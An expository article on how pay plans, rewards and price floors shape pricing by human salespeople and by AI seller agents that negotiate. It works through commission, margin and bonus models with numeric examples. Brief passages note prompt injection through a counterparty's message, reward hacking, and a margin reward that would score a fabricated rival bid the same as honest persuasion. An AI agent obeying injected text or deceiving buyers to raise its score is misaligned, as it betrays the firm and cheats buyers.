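# Objective design for AI sales agents given pricing discretion

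## How firms let salespeople and AI agents set prices

In delegated pricing, a firm lets whoever conducts a sale choose the price within limits set in advance. Sellers of machinery, insurance, cars and consumer loans work this way, and Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, call it the most common approach in many business-to-business markets. The sale may now be conducted by a seller agent, an AI system, typically built on a large language model, that negotiates or sets prices for a seller. Buyers use agents too. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), software already negotiates supplier contracts and closes deals, and companies still have to work out how much authority to give it.

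### One ordinary sale

A manufacturer offers a packaging machine at a list price of $50,000, the official price from which buyer and seller calculate discounts. The machine costs the firm $30,000 to build and deliver, so a sale at list price leaves a margin (price minus cost) of $20,000. The firm's salesperson can discount the machine by up to 10% without approval, so her pricing authority runs from $45,000, her price floor, to $50,000.

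A food company asks for a quotation on the machine. Its willingness to pay, the most it would pay, is $47,000, but nobody at the manufacturer knows that figure. The salesperson visits the plant, hears what a competitor has quoted, and suspects the figure is in the high $40,000s. If she holds out for the list price, the buyer goes elsewhere and the firm earns nothing. The buyer would accept $47,000, which gives the firm a margin of $17,000, or $45,000, which earns it $2,000 less.

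Now suppose the buyer offers $43,000 and says it will go no higher. The salesperson can repeat her offer of $45,000 or take the request to her manager. *Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) describes this arrangement among industrial equipment makers, where any discount beyond the authorised level needs the supervising manager's explicit approval. Approving the discount may well be right, since $43,000 still leaves a margin of $13,000. But the manager has to judge whether the buyer means it, and most of what he knows about the buyer comes from the salesperson.

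Trade usage of "floor" varies. Wiglaf Journal's *Sales, Marketing, Finance and Pricing in Price Management* defines the floor price as the minimum below which the company would rather walk away from the deal. This can be far below the salesperson's own limit. The packaging firm might walk away only below $36,000 but still want a manager to review any deal under $45,000. The higher limit is the one that matters for delegation, because it is the lowest price the seller may agree to alone.

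The main argument for letting salespeople set prices within a range is that they have information headquarters lacks, such as how eager a customer sounds. Where haggling is customary, buyers may also leave if the price is fixed, and many buyers respond better to a discounted price than to the same price with no discount attached. Phillips and colleagues use "discretion" only for varying the price according to what a particular customer seems willing to pay. If a price difference only reflects cost, as when one customer needs a more complex part or faster delivery, headquarters can write it into the price list instead.

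Setting prices at headquarters lets a firm pool data from every sale and change prices overnight. Salespeople also differ in skill, and the weaker ones tend to drop quickly to the lowest price they are allowed. As a compromise, a firm can give salespeople limited authority over prices, which keeps some of the benefit of good negotiators and caps the damage from the others.

### The principal-agent problem

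Economists call the firm the principal and the salesperson the agent. An AI seller is an agent in this sense as well as in the "AI agent" sense. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received that year's economics prize, attributes the difficulty to the combination of conflicting interests and the principal's inability to fully observe what the agent does. The firm could pay a flat salary and let salespeople set prices if they cared about profit exactly as the owners do, or it could order the right price itself if it could see everything they see.

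When setting prices, a salesperson has private information, meaning knowledge about the buyer that the firm does not share. When a signed contract for $45,000 reaches headquarters, nobody there can tell whether the discount saved the sale or wasted $2,000. Over-discounting is selling below the price that would earn the firm the most, given what the seller knows. A salesperson who suspects that the buyer would pay $47,000 but settles for $45,000 to finish early has over-discounted. If the salesperson had agreed to $45,000 after honestly misreading the buyer, that would be a mistake rather than over-discounting, but the firm would see an identical contract.

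The firm cannot pay directly for "the right price", so it pays for something it can measure, and people respond to what earns them money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of teachers. If a school ties their salaries to test scores, they may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that in such jobs weak incentives, or even a fixed salary, can serve the employer better than strong incentives.

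Hart's work adds that a contract that cannot specify what someone should do in every situation can still specify who has the right to decide, and that allocating this right is an alternative to paying for performance. Pricing authority is one such right, so a firm worried about discounts can change what it pays for, what it permits, or both.

### Commission, quota and bonus

A commission pays the salesperson a share of the commission base, which is usually revenue and sometimes margin. A quota is a sales target for a month, quarter or year, and a bonus is a lump sum for reaching it. *Bonuses versus commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) names commissions and quota-based bonuses as the two most common incentive plans.

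Many firms mix them. Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, describe the plan of a large American seller of durable office products, using records on 348 of its salespeople from 1999 to 2001. Salary averaged $3,585 a month. On top of it the firm paid:

| Element | Condition | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Every sale | 1.5% of revenue |
| Quarterly bonus | Meeting the quota in any of the first three quarters | $1,500 |
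| Annual bonus | Meeting the annual quota | $4,000 |
| Extra commission | Revenue beyond the annual quota | 3% of the excess |

For someone who met every quota, salary came to roughly half of total pay.

Under that plan, the salesperson earns a commission of $705 if she sells the packaging machine for $47,000 and $675 if she sells it for $45,000. The discount costs her employer $2,000 but costs her only $30, which is why revenue-based pay tends to pull prices down. If the sale would also complete her quarterly quota, she earns another $1,500 for closing it in time.

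A commission on margin would give the salesperson a reason to consider cost, but the managers whom Lo and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons for staying with revenue. Revenue is easy to observe. Margin depends on cost figures that the firm produces and the salesperson cannot check, just as the firm cannot check what the salesperson knows about the buyer. One manager said that margins "can be easily manipulated" and that a salesperson would never believe he was getting an honest number. The cost of a single sale is even harder to determine when the machine needs customising and a long installation.

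### How an AI agent gets its objective

An AI seller agent earns no commission. Its goals in a negotiation come from its training and from the text its operator gives it at deployment.

The simpler method is for the operator to give the model written instructions before the conversation starts, stating the goal and the limits in ordinary language. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested a language model instructed this way as a freight broker, a middleman who hires trucking companies to carry other firms' loads. The model received a minimum, target and maximum rate for each load, the current round number and an instruction about the deadline, and then negotiated at its own discretion. Because a broker buys transport, its hard limit is the maximum rate, rather than the minimum as it would be for a seller.

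Instructions are easy to write and quick to change, but the model may interpret them differently from one run to the next. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a counterparty's message as though its operator had written it. In their own design, a formula calculates each offer, starting at the minimum rate and moving towards the target as the rounds go by, and the language model only puts the number into words.

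Ordinary software can also enforce the limits. The quoting assistant in *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) can discount up to 8% off list and must keep a margin of at least 5% of the price. Code calculates both figures for every quote and sends any quote that breaks either limit to a human manager, regardless of the language model's answer. For the packaging machine, the 8% rule would set the price floor at $46,000, while the margin rule would be broken only below about $31,600 (with payment on delivery). In a test on simulated orders, these rules sent 643 of 1,512 decisions (42.5%) to the manager.

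The other route is reinforcement learning. The model conducts a large number of practice negotiations, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the behaviour behind high scores becomes more likely. The score is the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained a seller in simulated markets where it knew its own costs but had to infer the buyers' willingness to pay from what they wrote. For a single product, their reward comes down to

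reward = (price − cost) / (list price − cost)

with a price above list counting as list price. Ending without a sale scores 0. Quoting a price below cost scores −1, as do other breaches of the rules, such as offering an item that has already gone. The packaging machine would score 0.85 at $47,000, 0.75 at $45,000 and 0 if the buyer left.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which uses a reward of the same form, includes a transcript that illustrates the behaviour training has to correct. An untrained model was selling a baby product that cost $18.75, with a list price of $34.99. It accepted a buyer's offer of $19.00, reasoning that this was more than cost, and scored 0.015. It never approached another buyer in the same market who had a budget of $40.11.

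The two routes overlap in practice, because a model that an operator instructs to "maximise margin" already has tendencies from its training. Developers commonly train general-purpose models on human ratings of their answers, and those ratings tend to favour helpful, cooperative conversation. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one possible reason such models often put agreeableness ahead of profit when a counterparty pushes.

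### Proxies

A firm can only reward a salesperson or an AI model for something it can measure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the firm rewards in place of what it wants. One example is the close rate, the share of negotiations that end in a sale. Firms like this rate to rise because a lost customer brings in nothing, but a seller can push it towards 100% by accepting whatever buyers offer.

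Revenue is a better proxy because a sale at a higher price counts for more, but it leaves out cost. Selling the packaging machine for $29,000 adds $29,000 to revenue and loses the firm $1,000. Liu and colleagues report the share of items sold and the share of available margin captured as separate measures, and they note that revenue alone gives "an incomplete picture" for a seller dealing with several buyers.

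Margin is closer to what the firm wants, but it is still a proxy. A reward calculated from the final price is the same whether the seller persuaded the buyer honestly or invented a rival bidder, and it doesn't account for whether the buyer will return.

### A small market, and the question it poses

The effects of different rewards and limits are easiest to follow in a simple market where they can be calculated exactly. Suppose a product costs 30 per unit to supply. Each buyer wants one unit, and the most that buyers will pay is spread evenly between 40 and 100. The firm knows its cost and this range, but not how much any particular buyer will pay.

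Lo and colleagues' theory assumes that the most each buyer would pay is spread evenly across a range, for example from 40 to 100. If every buyer faces the same price *p* within that range, the share who buy is (100 − *p*)/60, so everyone buys at 40, half do at 70, and practically nobody does at 100. Even the least eager buyer would pay more than the product costs the firm, so both lose when a sale fails. Lo and colleagues set the list price at the top of the range, 100 in this example, because customers in the industry they study expect to pay no more than list price. The seller may or may not find out how much a particular buyer would pay. The price she offers depends on what she knows, what she is rewarded for and how far below list price she may go.

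Price discretion also affects buyers. Its purpose is to let sellers charge some customers more than others, and a buyer who knowingly agrees to a high price has not been cheated. Other practices are harder to defend. Phillips and colleagues mention class-action lawsuits in American car lending which alleged that discretion over loan prices led to discrimination against groups such as women and minorities. A firm can also refuse to honor its agent's offer. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because the terms were too good for the customer. The design problem is therefore to find an objective, limits and checks that make a seller with pricing authority price as the firm would wish, without cheating the buyer.

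## Theory: how the pay formula moves the price

### Commission on revenue

A salesperson who does not know a buyer's willingness to pay has to weigh a higher price against a greater risk of losing the sale. The balance depends on what a lost sale would cost her, and so on her pay. Lo and colleagues work out the price that a seller on a revenue commission would choose. Let vL and vH be the lowest and highest amounts that buyers would pay, *c* the cost of supply and *p* the price. If willingness to pay is spread evenly between vL and vH, the chance of a sale is (vH − p)/(vH − vL). A seller who receives a share *a* of revenue expects to earn

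a × p × (vH − p)/(vH − vL)

which is highest at p = vH/2. The firm's expected profit is

(p − c) × (vH − p)/(vH − vL)

which is highest at p = (vH + c)/2.

In the small market, where vL is 40, vH is 100 and *c* is 30, the seller picks a price of 50, while the firm wants 65. At 50, 83% of buyers accept and each sale has a margin of 20, so expected profit is 16.67 per buyer. At 65, only 58% accept, but the margin is 35 and expected profit is 20.42. These profits exclude the seller's pay. Lo and colleagues assume that the firm adjusts the fixed salary until total expected pay matches what the salesperson could earn elsewhere, so a larger commission comes with a smaller salary.

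Raising the commission rate does not correct the price. The rate *a* scales the seller's expected earnings by the same factor at every price, so it doesn't affect which price she prefers. On a 5% commission, she expects to earn 2.08 at a price of 50 and 1.90 at a price of 65. On a 10% commission, she expects 4.17 and 3.79. In both cases, she expects to earn about 10% more at 50 than at 65.

The two prices differ by c/2, because a seller on revenue commission prices as though the product cost nothing to supply. The lost profit is (c/2)²/(vH − vL), or 3.75 in this market. If the product cost 10 instead of 30, the loss would be 0.42. A revenue commission therefore does little harm when the product is a software licence, which costs almost nothing to supply, but much more when it is a machine.

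A seller who knows what the buyer is willing to pay has no reason to charge less. If the buyer would pay 80, charging 80 earns the most revenue and the most profit. The two coincide because Lo and colleagues assume that every buyer would pay more than the product costs. If the cost were 50, a seller on revenue commission would still sell to a buyer who would pay only 45, and the firm would lose 5.

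A seller who always knew the buyer's limit would earn the firm 40 per buyer, about twice what the best single price earns. In Lo and colleagues' model, a higher commission rate leads the seller to put in more effort, which raises the chance of learning the limit. The seller still guesses 50 when the limit is unknown, but has to guess less often. Before allowing for the cost of that effort, a revenue commission beats a fixed price of 65 if the seller learns the limit more than 16% of the time. Firms that cannot pay on margin therefore still have a reason to pay on revenue.

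Managers told Lo and colleagues that their salespeople do not automatically cut prices, because a lower price also reduces their commission, and that supervisors intervene when someone repeatedly gives large discounts. The model partly supports the managers' account. A seller on revenue commission lowers the price only to 50, although a price of 40 would guarantee the sale.

### Commission on margin

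If the firm instead pays the seller a share *a* of margin, her expected pay is *a* times the firm's expected profit. The same price is then best for both, and in the small market she chooses 65. *An Optimal Commission Plan for Salesmen's Control Over Price* (Weinberg, 1975) proves the general result that salespeople who control the price and earn a commission on gross margin maximise the company's profit when they maximise their own income. They need only a probabilistic estimate of how much they will sell at each price.

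The proof assumes that marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is constant. When a factory is near capacity and making the next machine requires overtime, a margin calculated from the usual cost overstates the profit on the sale, and the seller will price too low.

Attitudes to risk can also separate the two. Joseph (2001), in *On the Optimality of Delegating Pricing Authority to the Sales Force*, reviews earlier work suggesting that delegation is less profitable when the salesperson is risk averse. Suppose the commission on this one sale is her only income and her satisfaction grows with its square root, so that doubling her pay makes her only 41% better off. She would then choose a price of 53.33 instead of 65, giving up some margin to make the sale more likely. Someone who closes many small deals a month runs less risk on each and has less reason to lower the price.

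### Bonuses and thresholds

A bonus can undo the effect of a margin commission. Suppose that one more sale this quarter would earn the seller a bonus *B* on top of her share *a* of the margin. She now expects

[a × (p − c) + B] × (vH − p)/(vH − vL)

and the best price for her is

p = (vH + c − B/a)/2

With a commission of 10% of margin and a bonus of 2, B/a is 20 and the price falls from 65 to 55. The bonus has the same effect on her choice as a cut in cost from 30 to 10. Unlike under a plain revenue commission, the commission rate affects the price here, because a larger share of margin makes the bonus relatively less important. At 20% of margin, the same bonus lowers the price only to 60.

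The firm's expected profit per buyer, before it pays the seller, compares as follows in the small market:

| What the seller earns | Price she chooses | Buyers who accept | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fee per sale | 40 | 100% | 10.00 |
| A share of revenue | 50 | 83% | 16.67 |
| 10% of margin, plus 2 for the sale | 55 | 75% | 18.75 |
| A share of margin | 65 | 58% | 20.42 |

The discount depends on how much the next sale would raise the seller's chance of earning her quarterly bonus. If it would raise that chance by only 50 percentage points, the effective bonus is 1 and she charges 60. Once she has earned the bonus or given up on it, she charges 65 again. She can therefore charge two buyers with the same willingness to pay different prices a week apart, based only on her progress toward the bonus.

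Real bonuses can be large compared with the commission on one deal. Under the office-products plan that Chung and colleagues describe, one quarterly bonus equals the commission on $100,000 of revenue, twice the list price of the packaging machine. A seller one machine short of her quota would have good reason to cut the price as far as her pricing authority allowed. A revenue quota would still restrain her somewhat, because she would earn no bonus if the price were too low to fill the remaining gap.

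Owan, Tsuru and Uehara (2015), in *Incentives and gaming in a nonlinear compensation scheme*, found this kind of behaviour in transaction records from North American car dealerships. A salesperson's expected commission at these dealerships depended mainly on his place in the pay schedule on the day of the sale, and Owan and colleagues report that salespeople cut prices when the return to doing so was high. A commission rate that rises with sales creates a similar temptation. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, reports that this temptation cost one software vendor 6–8% of revenue.

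Some industries don't have this problem. The equipment managers Lo and colleagues interviewed said that quota bonuses were uncommon and typically made up no more than 5% of annual pay. An equipment sale can take months, so it would be hard to assign it to one year's quota.

### Discounts in place of effort

A salesperson paid a plain commission on margin may still discount too much, because she bears all the effort of getting a better deal and receives only part of the gain. Suppose the salesperson with the packaging machine earns 10% of margin. Holding out for $47,000 instead of $45,000 raises the margin by $2,000 and her commission by $200. If that would take another week of meetings, and she values the week at $500, she will settle at $45,000.

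Joseph places the effort earlier, when the salesperson decides whom to visit. He wrote partly in response to a 1979 survey of firms that paid on margin. The firms that gave salespeople the least pricing authority had the highest margins, which one would not expect from Weinberg's result.

In Joseph's model, customers buy one unit or none, and the product costs nothing to supply. Customers in segment A would pay between 1 − δ and 2 − δ, and those in segment B between 0 and 1, where δ is a small overlap between the segments. The firm tells the salesperson how many prospects to visit and can count the visits, but it cannot see how carefully she chose the prospects. If a share φ of her visits go to segment A, the effort of choosing them costs her λφ²/2 per visit, so each further increase in φ costs more than the last. On arrival she learns exactly what the customer would pay and charges that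 amount.

With full pricing authority, and a commission of *a* on margin, her best choice is

φ = a × (1 − δ)/λ

Here 1 − δ is the average amount by which a segment A customer outbids one from segment B. If the firm sets a price floor *f*, no higher than 1 − δ, the choice becomes

φ = a × (1 − δ + f²/2)/λ

Under the floor, she loses more from careless prospecting because she can no longer make up for a poor visit with a low price. The floor also prevents some sales to segment B, all of which would have been profitable.

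Whether a price floor raises the firm's profit depends on λ, the cost of careful prospecting. With δ at 0.1 and λ at 0.8, Joseph's formulas give a best commission of 25% under full authority. The salesperson then makes 28% of her visits to segment A and closes every sale, and the firm keeps 0.565 per visit after commission. With a floor of 0.9, the best commission is 48%. She then makes 78% of her visits to segment A, about one visit in five ends without a sale, and the firm keeps 0.581. The gain is less than 3%, but it comes from restricting a salesperson who reads every customer perfectly. Joseph stresses that the best commission rises when the firm limits her authority, because effort responds more strongly to pay when she can't easily discount instead.

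If careful prospecting takes a great deal of effort, the floor loses more from missed sales than it gains from the extra effort, and full authority is better. Joseph also finds full authority better when prospecting takes little effort, because commission alone then secures enough of it. This second finding looks weaker. With λ at 0.2, a 22% commission is enough to send every visit to segment A under full authority. With a floor of 0.9, a 15% commission is enough, and none of those customers are turned away. The firm should therefore prefer the floor there too, unless the lower pay makes the salesperson leave.

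The model leaves out bargaining. Customers each pay the most they would have paid, so every price is right and the waste comes from which customers the salesperson chooses. A firm that audited the discounts one by one would therefore find nothing wrong.

### Work that the pay formula leaves out

A higher commission helps in Joseph's model because better prospecting raises the margin on which the firm pays commission. But some of a salesperson's work doesn't raise measured results, such as giving honest delivery dates, warning a customer off an unsuitable product or telling headquarters what competitors charge. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show why strong incentive pay for measured work can be harmful when a job also includes work like this.

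Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor who divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care, which she cannot. He will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not mind how he divides it, so he will follow her wishes. Once she adds a reward for punctuality, time spent on care loses him money, and he moves all his attention to speed. If the job is worthless without any care, the best contract contains no reward for punctuality. They prove this even for a contractor who does not mind risk, so the result does not depend on the usual argument that incentive pay exposes people to bad luck.

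In less extreme cases the measured work should still earn something, but less than its full value. For an agent who is indifferent to risk, and who does some of the unmeasured work unpaid, their formula reduces to

pay rate = m − d × u

where *m* is the value to the firm of another hour of measured work, *u* the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and *d* the number of hours that the unmeasured work loses for each hour added to the other. Suppose an extra hour spent closing deals is worth $100 to a firm, an extra hour of looking after existing customers is worth $80, and each hour added to the first takes half an hour from the second. The best pay rate for closing deals is then $60 an hour instead of $100. If the two kinds of work support each other, *d* is negative and the rate should exceed $100.

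This limits what Weinberg's result can guarantee for pricing, because margin is still a proxy that leaves out honesty towards the buyer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask argument to AI systems that learn to score well on whatever their developers measure.

Holmström and Milgrom find some support in how firms organise selling. Earlier studies of electronic component makers compared districts where firms employed their own salespeople with districts where they used independent representatives. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that part of a salesperson's job is to build goodwill, which nobody can measure, and that an employee on weaker incentives will neglect it less. The pattern is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish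 it, because the studies had no data on goodwill.

A firm can also encourage a task by making competing tasks less attractive or forbidding them. Holmström and Milgrom call constraints "substitutes for performance incentives" and expect firms to use them most where performance is hard to assess.

### Rivals and the case against rewarding pure profit

A firm with rivals may do better by giving its managers a goal other than profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) study markets with few firms, where owners first choose how to pay their managers and the managers then compete. Miller and Pazgal's *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (2001) describes the pay in these models as a weighted difference between revenue and cost. The weights let an owner make a manager treat cost as higher or lower than it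 is.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 30 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their combined output. If both managers maximise profit, each makes 23.3 units, the price is 53.3 and each firm earns 544. If one owner instead pays her manager as though the product cost 12.5, he expands to 35 units, the rival cuts back to 17.5 because the extra output lowers the price, and the first firm's profit rises to 612.5. The second owner can do the same. When both owners choose their best response to the other's pay formula, each pays her manager as though the product cost 16. Each manager then makes 28 units, the price drops to 44 and each firm earns only 392.

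The direction reverses when firms compete by setting prices for products that are similar but not identical. Suppose each firm sells 100 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price, again at a cost of 30 per unit. Managers who maximise profit charge 86.7, and each firm earns about 3,211. If the owners choose the pay formula first, they choose one that makes managers treat the unit cost as 37.7. Both prices then rise to 91.8, and each firm's profit rises to about 3,344. A rival who expects a firm to keep its price high has less reason to cut its own. Sklivas's general result is that such pay formulas move quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

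The strategic argument does not justify paying a revenue commission to salespeople who negotiate. They compete mainly on price, and for price competition the argument implies that the pay formula should give cost more weight than it has in profit, whereas a revenue commission gives it none. Even in the quantity example, the best weight on cost is well above zero.

The price also depends on which pay formulas owners can choose from. Miller and Pazgal let owners tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit as well as the firm's own. In their example, production costs nothing, and each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Managers who care only about their own firm's profit would charge 0.67 under price competition and 0.80 under quantity competition. When owners choose how much weight each firm's profit gets in the pay formula, the price is 0.75 in both cases.

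Bhardwaj (2001), in *Delegating Pricing Decisions*, applies the idea to sales forces. Two firms pay risk-averse salespeople on margin, and each can quote its salespeople a "virtual" cost above the true one. When price competition is intense, both firms delegate pricing, the salespeople charge more than the firms would have, and both firms gain. When competition in selling effort matters more, the firms keep control of prices. The equipment managers expected salespeople to distrust their employer's margin figures, and in this model that distrust would be justified.

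These results depend on what rivals can see or infer. In the quantity example, an owner whose rival is committed to 28 units would earn 441 by secretly telling her own manager to maximise profit and make 21 units, against 392 under the announced scheme. The rival would expect this, so a promise he cannot check has no effect on him. Mishra and Prasad (2005), in *Delegating Pricing Decisions in Competitive Markets with Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, find that central and delegated pricing yield the same profit if firms and salespeople have the same information and firms can write the best possible contracts. They also find that if salespeople know more, there is always an equilibrium in which every firm sets prices centrally. Both findings can fail in models that restrict the form of the contracts or who can observe them, as the earlier models did. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026)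 extends this line of work to firms that commit themselves through the learning speed of their pricing software.

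## Theory: how much pricing authority to give

### Asking the salesperson what she knows

*Delegating Pricing Responsibility to the Salesforce* (Lal, 1986) formally models when a firm gains from letting its salespeople set prices. Delegation may earn more than central pricing if the salesperson knows more than her manager. If they have the same information, central and delegated pricing earn the same profit, because the manager can order any price the salesperson would have chosen.

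Lal compares letting the salesperson set prices with having headquarters set them without asking her for information. *Centralized Pricing Versus Delegating Pricing to the Salesforce Under Information Asymmetry* (Mishra and Prasad, 2004) finds that central pricing does at least as well as delegation if the salesperson's choice of contract can reveal what she knows, which requires that she already have the information when she chooses.

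Suppose some buyers would pay up to 50 and others up to 80, and the salesperson knows which kind she is facing. With full pricing authority and a 10% commission on revenue, she charges each buyer the full amount and earns 5 or 8. Now suppose the firm withdraws that authority and offers her two contracts, one that fixes the price at 50 and pays her 5 for a sale, and one that fixes it at 80 and pays her 8. If the buyer would pay 80, she chooses the second contract because it pays more. If the buyer would pay only 50, she chooses the first because she would lose the sale at 80. Prices, sales and her pay are the same as when she had pricing authority, but the firm has set both prices.

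The same construction applies to other pay plans and to any number of situations. The firm works out what the salesperson would do under delegation in each situation and writes a contract with that price and that pay. She has no reason to pick a contract meant for a different situation, because under delegation she could have charged that price and earned that pay but chose not to. Central pricing therefore cannot do worse than delegation. It may do better, because the firm can then change the contracts. For example, it could cut the pay for a sale at 80 from 8 to just above 5, and she would still choose that contract when the buyer could afford it. But a firm that delegates could save the same amount by changing its commission schedule, so this example gives no reason to prefer central pricing.

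Economists call the general form of this argument the revelation principle. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, credit Roger Myerson with showing in 1982 that a completely centralised organisation does at least as well as any other wherever the principle applies. They point out that the principle therefore cannot explain why so many organisations delegate.

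### What the contract has to do

A salesperson usually agrees to her pay plan before she meets most of the year's buyers. Her choice of plan could reveal what she knows about her territory, but not what a food company she visits six months later will pay for a packaging machine. To learn that, the firm would have to offer her a new choice of contracts for every deal.

The firm must also keep to the terms after the salesperson chooses a contract. Once she picks the contract for a price of 80, headquarters knows what the buyer would pay and may be tempted to renegotiate her share. Ham, in *Price Delegation*, a dissertation proposal that reviews this literature, doubts that a suitable contract exists if the parties can renegotiate. If headquarters commits to nothing and sets the price after hearing her report, a salesperson who wants lower prices than the firm does has reason to distort that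 report. Lo and colleagues leave this arrangement out of their model because, under their assumptions, earlier work by Wouter Dessein implies that the firm would prefer to delegate pricing whenever her report would be informative.

The value of delegation also depends on how many clauses a contract can contain. Melumad and colleagues treat a contract as a set of "if … then" clauses and assume that an unlimited number would cost too much to write and enforce. Their main result concerns a manager who hires a subcontractor, but they also discuss a single agent. If the agent can send the firm only a few different messages, delegation generally does better than having the firm decide, because the agent can base her decision on everything she knows. If the contract can cover only a few outcomes of any kind, delegation loses this advantage, because the firm must also limit the decisions she may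 take.

Suppose the salesperson in the small market always knows the buyer's limit but can report only "high" or "low". The firm does best by charging 76.67 after "high" and 53.33 after "low", which earns it 27.22 per buyer before her pay. With three possible reports, it would earn 30.63. With full authority, she would charge each buyer exactly their limit and earn the firm 40. But if the contract had to list each permitted price and had room for only two, she would choose between 76.67 and 53.33, and the firm would again earn 27.22. A firm can avoid a long list by writing a simple rule, such as "any price above 45,000", so the limit on messages seems more relevant to pricing than the limit on contract length.

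Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Price Delegation or Not*, find a case where the firm may prefer delegation even though it can write as many contracts as it needs. Their salespeople differ in ability, and the more able ones have better job offers elsewhere. Under central pricing, each contract states a price, a sales quota and a payment for meeting it. A payment large enough to keep an able salesperson may also attract a less able one, so the firm sometimes has to offer everyone the same contract, and everyone then charges the same price. With delegated pricing and a commission on margin, each salesperson can still choose a price that suits her ability, and the firm earns more. Delegation has this advantage when the outside offers differ moderately, or when both offers and abilities differ a great deal. Otherwise the firm earns the same under both arrangements.

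### The best price floor

Lo and colleagues study a much simpler contract, in which the firm pays a fixed share of revenue and chooses the range of prices it will allow. If pay cannot depend on what the salesperson reports, a menu of contracts is only a list of prices, and choosing from the menu amounts to having pricing authority over that list. Economists now call this constrained delegation, in which a principal limits the decisions open to a better-informed agent, who chooses within those limits. Bengt Holmström first analysed it in 1977. Lo and colleagues combine it with an idea from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's work on authority in organisations, that the agent needs a reason to become informed.

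In the model, with probability *q* the salesperson learns the buyer's willingness to pay and charges exactly that amount. Otherwise she has to guess what price to charge, and a revenue commission leads her to choose 50 in the small market instead of 65. A price floor *f* above 50 raises the price she chooses when guessing. It also prevents her from selling to buyers she knows would pay less than *f*, and all of those sales would have been profitable.

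Before pay, and with a floor high enough to raise the guess, the firm expects to earn

[q × ((vH + f)/2 − c) + (1 − q) × (f − c)] × (vH − f)/(vH − vL)

The last fraction is the share of buyers who would pay at least *f*. From those buyers, an informed seller gets (vH + f)/2 on average and an uninformed one gets *f*. For a fixed *q*, the expression is highest at

f = (c + (1 − q)vH)/(2 − q)

If the salesperson never learns anything, *q* is 0 and the best floor is 65, the price the firm would have set itself. She then gives the maximum discount on every sale. A manager who saw this in the records might suspect her of abusing her authority, even though she would be charging the price the firm wanted.

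If she learns the limit of one buyer in five, the formula gives a floor of 61.1. The firm then earns 22.69 per buyer, compared with 21.33 with no floor and 20.42 at a fixed price of 65. If she learns the limit of one buyer in two, the formula gives a floor of 53.3, and the firm earns 27.22 per buyer, less than the 28.33 it would earn with no floor.

The formula is wrong here because it relies on an uninformed seller always charging the floor, which she does only when the floor is at least vH/2, or 50 in this market. With a lower floor she would charge 50 anyway, so the floor only loses the firm sales. Even a floor above 50 can be worse than none. The formula still gives a floor above 50 for any *q* up to 0.6, but once *q* passes 0.34 the best policy jumps from a floor of about 58 to no floor. Lo and colleagues describe authority as widening gradually with the salesperson's knowledge. After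 this correction it still widens, but in the small market most of the change comes in a single step.

They also assume that the permitted prices should form one unbroken range. In this market, a range with a gap can do better. Suppose the firm allows a price of 40 or any price from 60 upwards. A seller who has to guess expects revenue of 40 whether she charges 40 or 60, so starting the upper range slightly below 60 makes her choose it. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay only 50 can still make the sale at 40. The firm earns 23.33 when *q* is 0.2, more than with the best floor. However, the model leaves out haggling, and a buyer who heard about the lower price would probably hold out for it.

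Expected profit per buyer in the small market, before pay, compares as follows:

| Pay and permitted prices | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 65 | 20.42 | 20.42 |
| Revenue commission, no floor | 21.33 | 28.33 |
| Revenue commission, best floor above 50 | 22.69 | 27.22 |
| Revenue commission, 40 or at least 60 | 23.33 | 28.33 |
| Margin commission, no floor | 24.33 | 30.21 |

The last row has the highest value in both columns. A seller on margin commission already guesses 65, so a floor would only stop her from making profitable sales to buyers whose limits she knows. In this model, a price floor partly corrects for a poor commission base, and a firm that can pay commission on margin does not need a floor.

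### When learning takes effort

Lo and colleagues then let *q* depend on the salesperson's effort, which costs her more for each further improvement. How hard she tries depends on how much she would gain from knowing the buyer's limit. With a commission of *a* on revenue and a floor above vH/2, knowing it raises her expected pay per buyer by

a × (vH − f)²/(2(vH − vL))

At a 5% commission and a price floor of 61.1, her reward for learning is 0.63, whereas with no floor it would be 1.42. The floor more than halves the reward because it rules out many of the prices at which she could have used what she learned.

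Suppose all the salesperson's knowledge comes from effort, and with a 5% commission and no floor she learns the limit of 20% of buyers. Under Lo and colleagues' assumptions about effort, a 10% commission would double this to 40%. The profits below are net of the cost of her effort, which the firm has to cover in her pay. At 5%, the best floor is about 62 and earns the firm slightly more than no floor (21.26 against 21.19), even though she then learns the limit of only 8% of buyers. At 10%, the firm earns 25.43 with no floor and only about 22.6 with the best floor above 50. A higher commission therefore goes with wider authority, because a better-informed salesperson makes fewer low guesses.

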